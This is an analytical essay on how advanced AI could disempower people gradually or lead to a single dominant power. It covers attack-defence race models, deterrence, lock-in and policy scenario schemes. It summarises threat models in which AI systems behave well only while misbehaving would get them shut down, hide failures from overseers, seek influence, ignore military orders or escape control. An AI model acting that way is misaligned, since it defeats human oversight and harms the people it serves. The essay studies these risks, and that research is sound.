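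AI could remove these reasons one at a time. If a state taxes all income at the same rate and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, the share of revenue that comes from wages also falls from 60% to 5%. If police and soldiers were automated, there would be nobody to refuse an order. Davidson and colleagues describe coups in which someone plans this automation, but in this scenario each ministry automates to save money. Elections might continue while politicians chose among options that AI systems had prepared, under laws too complex for citizens to understand.

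The links that might let people use one institution to repair another can also spread damage, as when the tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence both policy and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem to another institution. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the state restricts AI-made media to protect culture, it gains power over what people hear. Giving voters more direct control would make the state more vulnerable to whatever is shaping their opinions.

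Throughout this process, every AI may do exactly what its owner asked. The tax office's AI collects taxes and the newspaper's AI finds readers. The owners also respond sensibly to their own circumstances, yet the result may be something hardly any of them wanted.

The weakest step in the argument is from "institutions no longer need people" to "institutions no longer serve people". Rich countries spend heavily on retired people, whose work they no longer need. This suggests need isn't the only thing that makes institutions serve people, though pensioners also vote, have paid taxes and have children who work.

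### Two earlier stories

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. An AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can score that result. Similarly, reducing reported crimes is easier than preventing crime.

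Christiano expected the gap between the two kinds of goal to widen as AI improved. Police forces would hide their failures and suppress complaints. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, while their advisers manipulated them into believing that their money was changing the world. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, because for a while they really would be getting richer.

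In the second half of his story, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as misbehaving would get them shut down. Then a war or a serious cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures from which people can't recover. People could also lose control quietly, when military leaders give an order and the automated army ignores it.

Christiano was describing what might happen if developers failed to make AI try to do what its users intend. A system that hides crime from the police chief who runs it isn't aligned with what he wants. So Christiano's story shows how a world of many powers could go wrong without a sudden takeover, but not that this could happen if every AI were aligned with its owner.

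Critch's (2021) *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* centres on competition. In its main story, software that recommends business decisions becomes good enough to replace managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, because they negotiate faster than people can. In time they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. It sells people cheap and plentiful goods, so nobody can prove in court that it harms them. By the time people realise that the companies' aims don't include human survival, the factories are too well defended to shut down, and industry gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

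Critch then retold the story with different details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another banks automate to keep up with the companies instead of being bypassed, but the ending is the same. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the stray rejoins them, and it makes little difference who is in front. Correcting a single company would likewise achieve little, because its competitors would take its business. Critch therefore wanted to reduce competitive pressure as well as give AI systems better aims.

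The three versions end alike because Critch wrote them that way, so they illustrate the process without showing that it is likely. Kulveit and colleagues quote his later estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that chance falling between 2030 and 2040. This is one researcher's judgement and isn't based on a model or data set.

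His companies also pursue aims that nobody chose, left over from training. A company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders could automate just as fully, join the same network and still pay its profits to people. Competition would force the company to be efficient, but not obviously to use the proceeds against its owners. So the claim that aligning each AI with its owner isn't enough depends on the rest of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, about what happens to people who own little and to the state that protects everyone's property.

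### Evidence so far

No economy yet runs without people, so nobody has observed the whole process. The nearest historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on oil or other resource income and need relatively little from their citizens. Governments that don't tax their people face less political participation, and they can use their wealth to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues give no figures for this. Norway is one exception, a stable democracy that earns a great deal from oil. It was a democracy before it found oil, so institutions that already work may survive a fall in the state's dependence on its people. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs their labour, so it is only a partial test.

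In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. An automated tool rated the conversations, without exposing users' private data, for three risks: that a user would come away with false beliefs about reality, leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it take decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values.

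Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week, a rate of one in ten thousand would still mean 80,000 such conversations a week. Cases were more frequent in conversations about relationships and health. Some users had the AI write every message to a romantic partner and sent the messages unchanged. A few later regretted it because the words weren't their own.

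Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate or severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend is uncertain because the kind of user who sends feedback may have changed over that time. Users also rated the conversations with these risks more favorably than average. This finding is the most relevant to gradual disempowerment because it gives companies that compete for users a reason to offer more such conversations.

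Sharma and colleagues, however, examine whether a person's beliefs, judgements and actions are sound by that person's own standards, while Kulveit and colleagues predict a loss of influence. Someone could meet all of those standards and still have no influence over the economy or the state. To connect the two, Sharma and colleagues suggest that people working with AI assistants will displace people working alone before AIs work independently, and that the economy and culture will drift if the assisted workers are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well. They did not test this connection.

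Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, offers a simulation. He argues that AI systems which reward attention will push governments from one visible crisis to the next, and that the officials who could think further ahead will leave or lose their skills. His model tracks C, the capacity of people in government to question and change what the AI recommends:

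C next year = C this year × (1 − δD − α)

Here D is the share of decisions that people hand over to AI, δ is the yearly loss of capacity from handing them over, which Sahoo sets at 8%, and α is the yearly loss when people stop using their judgement, which he sets at 9%. If people hand over every decision, capacity shrinks by 17% a year, and about 6% of it remains after 15 years. He puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, or 8 to 50 years with other plausible rates.

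Each term in Sahoo's equation subtracts something, so capacity can never rise, and different rates can only change how long the decline takes. This is why the outcome is the same at every rate, which Sahoo finds significant. In his results, capacity recovers under his full package of reforms, which includes protected budgets for long-term planning and decisions reserved for people, but the printed equation can't produce a recovery.

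He also found that United States federal spending on prevention, such as preparedness and long-term planning, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. He reports this as a fall from 86% to 52% of federal spending, which can't be right because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. The percentages would fit if they were shares of prevention and crisis spending combined. AI did not set those budgets, so they show at most that governments find it hard to return to long-term work after a crisis.

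Better evidence would require an agreed way to measure influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework to define it, even for military systems alone, and that people might not detect it until they had already given up authority. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. Each can be measured, but none directly shows whether people could still change course.

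### Would loyal AIs warn their owners?

An AI aligned with what its owner wants should warn the owner if they are about to lose influence. Christiano's manipulated investors wouldn't exist in a world of such AIs. This is a serious objection to the claim that people could still lose influence, but its strength depends on why they hand over control.

Suppose two rival states are deciding whether to automate their governments and economies. Automating gives a state 2 units of extra output. It also gives the state a 3-unit advantage if its rival hasn't automated, and the rival loses the same amount. The state's people lose influence that they value at 4 units. The first state's results are then:

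| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps people in charge** | 0 | −3 |
| **State automates** | 2 + 3 − 4 = +1 | 2 − 4 = −2 |

Each state does better by automating, whatever its rival does, so both end up at −2 when both could have had 0. An honest AI adviser in each capital would explain this to its government and still recommend automating.

Besides warning their governments, loyal AI advisers could help them cooperate. The states face a prisoner's dilemma, and Tennenholtz's programs show how players might escape one if they can read each other's commitments. Loyal AIs might be better than diplomats at drafting a treaty and checking that both sides keep it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list AI delegates and better bargaining tools among the possible remedies. If the AIs are loyal and commitments can be made binding, the danger becomes a bargaining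 problem that everyone can see.

The example also assumes that a government cares about its people's loss. A company's AI might tell its owners that automation will leave most workers without influence, and the owners might not mind, since others would bear the loss. An AI aligned with everyone whose interests matter, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would prefer, would take that loss into account, but an AI aligned only with its owners would do so only if they cared about it.

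### Do capital and votes protect people?

Another objection is that people will still own the machines, so they could live as investors while AIs did the work, and use their wealth to get what they want. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, accepts that this is possible and thinks it may be the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view. But he doesn't expect it by default in a competitive AI economy, even if people own all the capital at the start.

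His example, as Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, is the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning the old sources of wealth didn't give it control over the new ones.

The comparison has limits. An aristocrat who bought shares in railways could keep up without knowing how to build one, and investors today can do the same much more easily. The example also shows influence passing from one group of people to another, rather than away from people altogether. Finally, owners whose AIs reliably pursue their interests are better placed than aristocrats whose stewards were dishonest.

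Even so, ownership protects people only while the state enforces it. A government that no longer needed its citizens would have less reason to respect their property, and owners might lose it lawfully through contracts and regulations they couldn't follow. Owners who spend much of their income also fall behind those who reinvest it, as in the earlier growth example. And many people own little, so ownership would protect only a minority unless governments first spread it more widely.

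For everyone else, the main protection is the vote. Voters can require the state to tax capital and share the proceeds. Because the state can force companies to pay, this doesn't rely on their generosity, but it works only as long as the state obeys its voters. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that a society with an entrenched ruling caste makes gradual catastrophes more likely, because those in power have less incentive to care about people.

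Davidson and colleagues propose that military AIs should follow the law. They designed this proposal to prevent coups, but it may also help here. AIs that refuse illegal orders could replace some of the protection that people have lost, but not all of it, because a parliament might weaken its citizens' rights legally.

### Can governments and the public resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that these scenarios are too neat. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In both, feedback makes matters worse but never slows the process down, and society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks they treat technology as the main agent of change, even though people have often organised against new technologies, redirected them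 or declined to use them.

Jedlička also stresses that people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. The expectation of powerful AI could likewise provoke major social conflict before such AI arrives. He calls such a break a "social singularity", after which the gradual path might branch, reverse or end abruptly.

This is a fair criticism of how the scenarios treat politics, although Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice the problem and stop it. They answer that limits on AI usually sacrifice something valuable, and that the greater the sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to evade the rule. If only some countries accept the sacrifice, the countries whose people have the least influence may end up with the most powerful economies. In Critch's third version, countries with loose rules boom, and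 stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they will be poorly directed. All three accounts include opposition that is expected to fail, but none shows that it must.

Expectations can also work against people. In the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, people who expect AI to replace them stop acquiring skills, which makes the replacement more likely. Jedlička's comparison to a bank run would fit this as well as it fits a revolt.

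Past cooperation has depended largely on how much restraint cost. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and industry found substitutes. Governments have moved much more slowly on fossil fuels, despite decades of warnings, because so much of the economy runs on them. If AI were producing most of the world's income, restraining it would be more like cutting fossil fuels than phasing out those chemicals. Restraint would be cheaper before then, and people would have more bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues believe it is still possible to intervene, but say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan.

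### What the number of powers changes

If this argument is even partly right, alignment and a balance of power are not enough for people to keep their influence. A dozen democracies whose AIs all obey their owners could remain democracies or become societies that their citizens can no longer steer. A scheme that puts polarity first would place both futures in the same category.

The argument also affects Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's preference for many powers. They count only AGIs that share humanity's values, and an AGI aligned with its owner may not share them. Many powers could therefore be "aligned" in their engineers' sense while the portfolio contains much less of what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein value.

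Yet the number of powers still matters if competition causes the loss of influence. In the two-state example, the 3-unit advantage exists only because each state has a rival. A singleton that cared about its people would weigh 2 units of output against 4 units of lost influence and keep people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes and others, who studied competition between states and concluded that under such pressure "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

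The number of great powers is a poor measure of this pressure, however. Two hostile superpowers may push each other harder than twelve states that trade and keep binding treaties. Companies drive most of the events in Critch's story, and their competition could take place within a single country or under a world government that allowed free markets. Yet the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on aligning AI, lists his post under multipolar scenarios, which Critch himself defines by the presence of several AI-enabled superpowers.

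Going through the pressures one at a time shows which of them a singleton would remove:

| Pressure to replace people | Several powers | Singleton |
|---|---|---|
| Military and economic rivalry between states | Present | Gone |
| Competition between companies | Present | Present, unless the singleton limits it |
| Cheaper and more consistent administration | Present | Present |
| Rulers' wish for officials who never refuse orders | Present | Present |
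| Competition for people's attention | Present | Present, unless the singleton controls the media |

Only the first disappears automatically. Sahoo's mechanism also works without a foreign rival, because it operates inside one government that keeps reacting to crises. Christiano thought very fast progress would leave the basic problems much the same but confine them to a single AI laboratory. The laboratory's leaders could form a singleton and later discover that they had only nominal authority over its systems.

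A singleton might even need its people less than rival states do. In Tilly's account, states built schools and extended rights partly because they had to compete with their neighbours when educated workers and willing soldiers were an advantage. Competition gave those rulers a reason to serve their people, but after AGI it may do the opposite. A singleton would have no rivals, so it would face neither pressure. It would also lose a safeguard that Kulveit and colleagues find in the history of culture, where harmful customs tended to die out when the communities that held them lost to others.

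A singleton does gain the freedom to be inefficient. It could keep people in offices, courts and workplaces even if this lowered output somewhat, and no rival would overtake it. It could also adopt Sahoo's reforms, which deliberately slow government down, much more easily than a state in a race could. Whether it used that freedom would depend on who controlled it. Suppose its ruler felt only a quarter of the public's loss, or 1 unit instead of 4. Automating would then be worth 2 − 1 = 1 to him, and he would do it even without a competitor. An elected world government would have to answer to the people who bore the whole loss, as long as they noticed it in time to vote on it.

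The hardest case is a superintelligence that carries out everyone's considered wishes, as Yudkowsky proposed. People under it might get nearly everything they wanted while doing no work that mattered and making no decision that the machine couldn't have made for them. Kulveit and colleagues define people as disempowered if they can't meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Whether that describes these people depends on how the machine would respond if they changed their minds. If it would change course, they have more influence than most voters do today. If it kept serving the wishes they had when it was switched on, they would have lost their influence under a single power that was aligned with what they once wanted.

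## Is multipolarity an endpoint or a phase?

A world of several powers may be only a stage on the way to a single power, although the comparisons so far have treated both as settled conditions. If it is only a stage, polarity would do badly on the durability test.

### The singleton hypothesis

In 2005, Bostrom proposed the singleton hypothesis, that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thought it more likely true than not, partly because human societies had grown from bands to states and partly because technologies such as better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI would make central control easier. He also argued that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could stop everyone else from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depended on.

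Support for a singleton might also grow as arms races and similar problems became more obvious, if solving them does require a single authority. A catastrophe might speed this up, since both the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars. But Bostrom noted that cryptography could hide more of the economy from a central controller, and that people might resist a singleton if they thought its disadvantages outweighed its benefits.

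The historical trend is his weakest reason. The League of Nations collapsed, and the United Nations cannot override its strongest members. UN membership has risen from 51 states in 1945 to 193, largely because empires broke up.

His suggestion that a singleton might be perpetually stable matters more. Suppose a world of several powers has a 1% chance each year of turning into a singleton. It then has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. If singletons never break up, nearly every future that is long enough ends with one, however small the yearly chance. If they break up at the same rate as they form, the world will spend about half its time as a singleton and half with several powers.

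The yearly chance that multipolarity ends may not stay constant, however. It might be 5% for twenty years, while AI quickly changes the balance of power, and almost zero afterwards. Multipolarity would then have about a 36% chance of lasting indefinitely. Whether it is a phase therefore depends on how likely it is to end during the transition and how far that risk falls afterwards.

### A race between attack and defence

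Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the transition as a race between two AGIs. The leader attacks as soon as it can, because a rival might later interfere with its plans, and the follower tries to finish its defence first. An attack here means anything that permanently disempowers an undefended rival. Four lengths of time enter the model:

- Takeoff time runs from when an AGI comes into existence until it is acting freely and can plan an attack or a defence.
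- Lag time is how long after the leader the follower begins its takeoff.
- Attack time and defence time are how long each takes to plan and carry out.

The leader can strike after its takeoff time plus the attack time. The follower is safe after the lag time, its own takeoff time and the defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so one power results if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

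For example, if an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the follower lags by 51, the leader wins by a day because the follower's defence is only ready on day 101. If a shortage of computing power makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the follower is safe after 126. Slowing both sides down helps the follower because the lag stays the same.

Nobody knows these durations, but it is possible to reason about their order. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack. That person might assign these probabilities:

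| Order, longest first | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 70% | One power |
| Lag, defence, attack | 20% | One power |
| Defence, attack, lag | 1% | One power |
| Defence, lag, attack | 1% | One power |
| Attack, lag, defence | 4% | Depends on whether lag and defence together exceed attack |
| Attack, defence, lag | 4% | Depends on whether lag and defence together exceed attack |

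The top four rows add up to 92%, and some of the remaining 8% may also produce one power, so the chance of one power is at least 92%. That figure is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. With an attack of about 30 days, a lag of about 15 and a defence of about 3, it falls to roughly 0.3%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think there is a provisional case that attacks will be quicker than both defences and lags. They draw on cybersecurity research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found. The defender can gain the advantage once it has the resources to find nearly all the flaws. Advanced AI might supply those resources, so evidence from today's computer networks may be a poor guide.

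The simplest version of the model rests on eight assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four and discuss the others more briefly:

| Assumption | What may change without it |
|---|---|
| The leader can only attack and the follower can only defend | Little, since a follower that attacks risks being struck before it is ready |
| Both act automatically | The leader may hold back if a failed attack would cost it trade or bring retaliation |
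| Each knows who is ahead | An AGI that is unsure has more reason to defend |
| There are only two AGIs | One power becomes less likely, because the leader must beat every rival |
| An attack succeeds if, and only if, the defence is unfinished | Success becomes a matter of probability, and takeoff speed may matter after all |
| There is only one round | A leader that fails could try again |
| Neither knows what the other has decided | A follower that sees an attack coming will defend |
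| Bargaining cannot prevent conflict | Several powers become more likely if the leader gains enough from trade |

The model's most important assumption here is that the race has a single round, so it can show whether several powers survive the arrival of AGI but not whether they last. A "multipolar outcome" in this model means that the follower completed its defence once. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that a successful defence could stop all future attacks, but new weapons might restart the race. If each new generation of weapons gave some power a 10% chance of defeating the rest, the chance that a single power had won would pass 50% by the seventh.

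The assumption about bargaining is also doubtful. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it by arguing that concessions would not protect the follower, since the leader would still gain by attacking afterwards. But AGIs that could make binding promises or merge would not have this problem, although merging would itself leave only one power.

People could influence several of these quantities. They could find and repair flaws before AGI arrives, or make AGIs different enough that no single attack works on all of them. Funding more AGI projects would also shorten the lags, but it would make it harder to agree not to build any power-seeking AGI.

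### How far ahead are today's leaders?

Recent lags between AI models give a rough idea of one of these durations. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The next 17 models to lead it, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

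These figures are for individual models, and a developer's new model can overtake its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, which makes leads look shorter than they are.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. That estimate counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier leading closed model if its score isn't significantly lower. Requiring a higher score raises the gap to six months. Even six months may be too small, because open models do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best systems.

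The gap is similar or larger in cybersecurity, the skill closest to the attacks in the model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best open-weight model with the best closed models. Between countries, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months.

If such lags carried over to AGI and a defence took ten days, a leader seven weeks ahead would have to disable its rival within 59 days, and a leader seven months ahead would have more than 200 days. But the lags may not carry over, because the figures compare released models, while the most dangerous lead would probably be inside a company or a government. Also, if AI sped up research tenfold, a seven-week lead would equal about 70 weeks of progress at the current pace.

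Policy can also change the lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late 2026 that tighter chip controls and stronger defences against training models on a rival's outputs might push Chinese models as far as nine months behind. On 3 December, however, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but they show how rough estimates of the lag are, even for models that are open to inspection.

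### Winning by growth

A country might also gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as speculative.

A small difference in growth rates can greatly increase a leader's share of world output if it lasts. Suppose a leader produces 60% of world output and grows by 30% a year, while everyone else produces 40% and grows by 25%. The ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's starts at 1.5 and rises by 4% a year (1.30/1.25 = 1.04), so after t years it is 1.5 × 1.04^t. The leader has 69% of world output after ten years and 91% after fifty.

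Davidson's reason to expect such a difference is that AGI would let an economy turn its output into more labour, by building more machines that can do any job. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger, so larger economies would grow faster. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − gt)

Here Y₀ is starting output and g is the starting growth rate. If the leader starts with 60% of output and a growth rate of 30%, everyone else starts with 40% and a growth rate of 20%. After three years the leader has 86% of output. The formula gives infinite output a few months later, so it can describe only a short burst of growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

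Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, which makes it harder for the leader to pull ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the other three-quarters could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks this is plausible, because a rise like Britain's during the industrial revolution would take the United States to about 70%, and the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

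Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. If copying let everyone else grow at 30% while the leader grew at 25%, the leader's share would fall from 60% to about 50% in ten years. Copying would be hard to prevent because American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. If an AI showed German workers how to build robots in German factories, the new robots would stay in Germany. Davidson concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest only through a coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks an American-led bloc that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries is most likely to try this, though a small group that had seized control of a state might too.

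He thinks it less likely, but not impossible, that a single company could outgrow the world. If a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world.

Growth alone might not make one country's lead permanent, because others could catch up once there was little new technology left to discover. Resources in space could make it permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries claimed the rest in proportion to their output when one of them produced 90% of the world's total, that country would keep roughly that share even after the others had copied its technology.

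### What could keep several powers in place?

A leader that grows from 60% to 69% in a decade gives its rivals plenty of warning, and Davidson deliberately leaves out how they might respond. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes one answer, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival nearing dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on its data centres. Every state would expect this, so none would try for dominance. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens action before the rival has the AI it might attack with.

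The plan depends on states noticing in time. One premise of *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, is that China will monitor American AI development closely. The paper also holds that a misaligned American superintelligence would be as bad for China as American dominance, so China would have a reason to intervene either way. But noticing may not be enough. The forum post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a scenario in which rivals discover a project, which then offers them token concessions and uses the months this gains to achieve dominance. Foreign governments took two years to carry out inspections after a defector revealed the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme.

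Threats of sabotage can also lead to actual sabotage. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In a single round, each side does best by sabotaging the other, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. Repeated rounds, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first all make the race less stable. Cooperation becomes more plausible only when Root adds risks that both sides share, such as misaligned AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* accordingly proposes replacing the threat of preventive attack with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

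*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* treats MAIM as an intermediate state that might delay superintelligence by a few decades at most. It argues that if one state after another gains a decisive advantage, one of them will eventually use it to entrench itself. The post estimates about a 58% chance of existential catastrophe, 17% of a unipolar outcome and 25% of a multipolar one. These are one person's guesses, but they imply that if the world avoids catastrophe, it is more likely to end up multipolar than unipolar.

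That result depends partly on what the post counts as multipolar. In one of its multipolar stories, the nuclear states jointly build a single superintelligence that shapes the rest of history according to their wishes. Bostrom would probably call that a singleton. In another, MAIM holds until AIs enforce a treaty that prevents any nation from taking over a large part of the others. This is closer to a lasting balance, but the enforcers would have some of a singleton's powers.

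Strong defence could preserve several powers without a treaty. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence after AGI, even a country with 91% of world output could not safely invade a nuclear-armed state that had the other 9%.

Weaker powers might also combine against the strongest. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects coalitions of AI agents to check any would-be hegemon, as coalitions of states have sometimes done. If four powers hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the world's AI hardware, the three smaller ones together outweigh the largest. They can't once the largest passes 50%, which is also the share Davidson's leader needs. Even before then, the power with 30% might join the leader, giving the two a 70% majority. And a leader that seems unthreatening, as the United States did to its European allies after 1945, may never face a coalition.

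### Can a single power come apart?

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might not stay united. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another until the other 49 were economically irrelevant. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first 51. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy, or a single country whose government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

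Bostrom's definition allows many singletons to coexist in the universe if they are too far apart to affect one another. A singleton that settled distant galaxies could therefore become several, without a rebellion, once the expansion of space put those galaxies beyond each other's reach. If that singleton had emerged from a multipolar world, there would then be several powers again.

A singleton can also change without splitting. Its laws, its rulers and the values it enforces could all be different after a thousand years, but a scheme based only on polarity would still classify it the same way.

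### Lock-in

Lock-in could hold any of these arrangements in place. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals exactly, and to build institutions that pursued those goals competently for millions of years or more.

Institutions have usually changed because their leaders died, successors reinterpreted the founders' wishes, or officials and soldiers stopped obeying. AI could remove all three causes. Software doesn't age, and an institution could keep many copies of its founding goals and compare them to correct errors. Loyal AIs could then carry out those goals without reinterpreting them. To last, the institution would also need to be safe from outsiders, as a singleton already is.

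Several powers could lock themselves in too, but they would have to lock in the balance between them as well as their own governments. If AIs enforced a treaty between two dictatorships, and nobody could change the AIs, both dictatorships might last forever. A dozen democracies could guarantee one another's independence in the same way. An outcome therefore lasts because something locks it in, which could happen with one power or several.

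In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill therefore thinks major new laws and institutions should expire unless people reauthorise them, perhaps after 20 years or after AIs have done a set amount of computing. The computing limit matters if AIs can do centuries' worth of thinking in a year. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to lapse after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation".

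Temporary terms can also make agreement easier. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent terms opened after five years, and those terms took effect four years later. According to MacAskill, the interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He would apply the same approach to the rights of AIs, the use of space resources and perhaps any joint project to build AGI, because he thinks people are not yet wise enough to settle these questions permanently.

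An expiry date works only if someone can enforce it. Intelsat's members could have left or refused the permanent terms. If a joint AGI project became a singleton during its interim period, its members might be unable to make it give up power when that period ended. Temporary arrangements therefore work best while there are still several powers, or where one power has strong internal checks. MacAskill would also delay the race for space resources, because those resources could make a temporary lead permanent.

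### Recording the path

A scheme can handle changing polarity by recording a path instead of one label. The path needs the number of powers at each stage, who those powers were and how the number changed:

| Number of powers | Early powers | How the number changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve, then one | Mostly democracies | They merged under a treaty that they could renegotiate | An elected world government |
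| Twelve, then one | Several democracies and a larger dictatorship | The dictatorship outgrew the rest and claimed the solar system | A world dictatorship |
| Two throughout | Two one-party states | It didn't, because AIs enforced a treaty between them | Two locked-in dictatorships |
| Four, then one, then several | Two states and two companies | One state won, and its distant colonies later passed out of reach | Several singletons with similar origins |

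The top two rows both begin with twelve powers and end with one, but one ends in a world government and the other in a dictatorship. They differ in who the early powers were and how they gave up their independence.

The early distribution of power matters because a lead tends to carry over into whatever arrangement follows. In the 60:40 example, whoever starts with 60% ends up with 91%. MacAskill thinks a single project that develops superintelligence could evolve into something like a world government, and that the rules of its governing board could shape politics for a very long time. Smaller states may also have more influence early than later. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential parts of the chip supply chain, so they could bargain for a share of control while new chip factories are still slow to build.

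A path also needs dates, because a balance of four powers that lasts ten years may matter only for who wins, while one that lasts five centuries is the main condition under which many generations live. An author who still wants to call a future "multipolar" should therefore say when it would be multipolar and for how long.

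## What do published scenario schemes put first?

Schemes written for governments tend to begin with polarity or something close to it, because a government needs to know who its rivals will be. Schemes for the general public more often begin with whether people will be alive, free or equal.

### Counting who has AGI

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report, sort eight scenarios by two axes. One axis is how centralised the development of AGI is, and the other is who gains power as a result:

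| | The United States gains power | Its adversaries gain power | Both lose power | AGI development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely** | A coalition of democracies pulls ahead | A second cold war | AGI spreads to companies, criminals and radicals, and states struggle to cope | A treaty restricts AGI after an accident, and both sides cheat |
| **One actor leads** | American dominance, as in the 1990s | Chinese dominance | AGIs escape control and form the strongest coalition | China turns to force because it fears falling behind for good |

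Pavel and colleagues looked for eight extreme futures that would matter a great deal if they happened, rather than the eight most likely. They chose centralisation partly because the 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers they interviewed regularly named it as an important influence on the outcome, and partly because governments can affect it, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips. The second reason matches the leverage test for a main axis.

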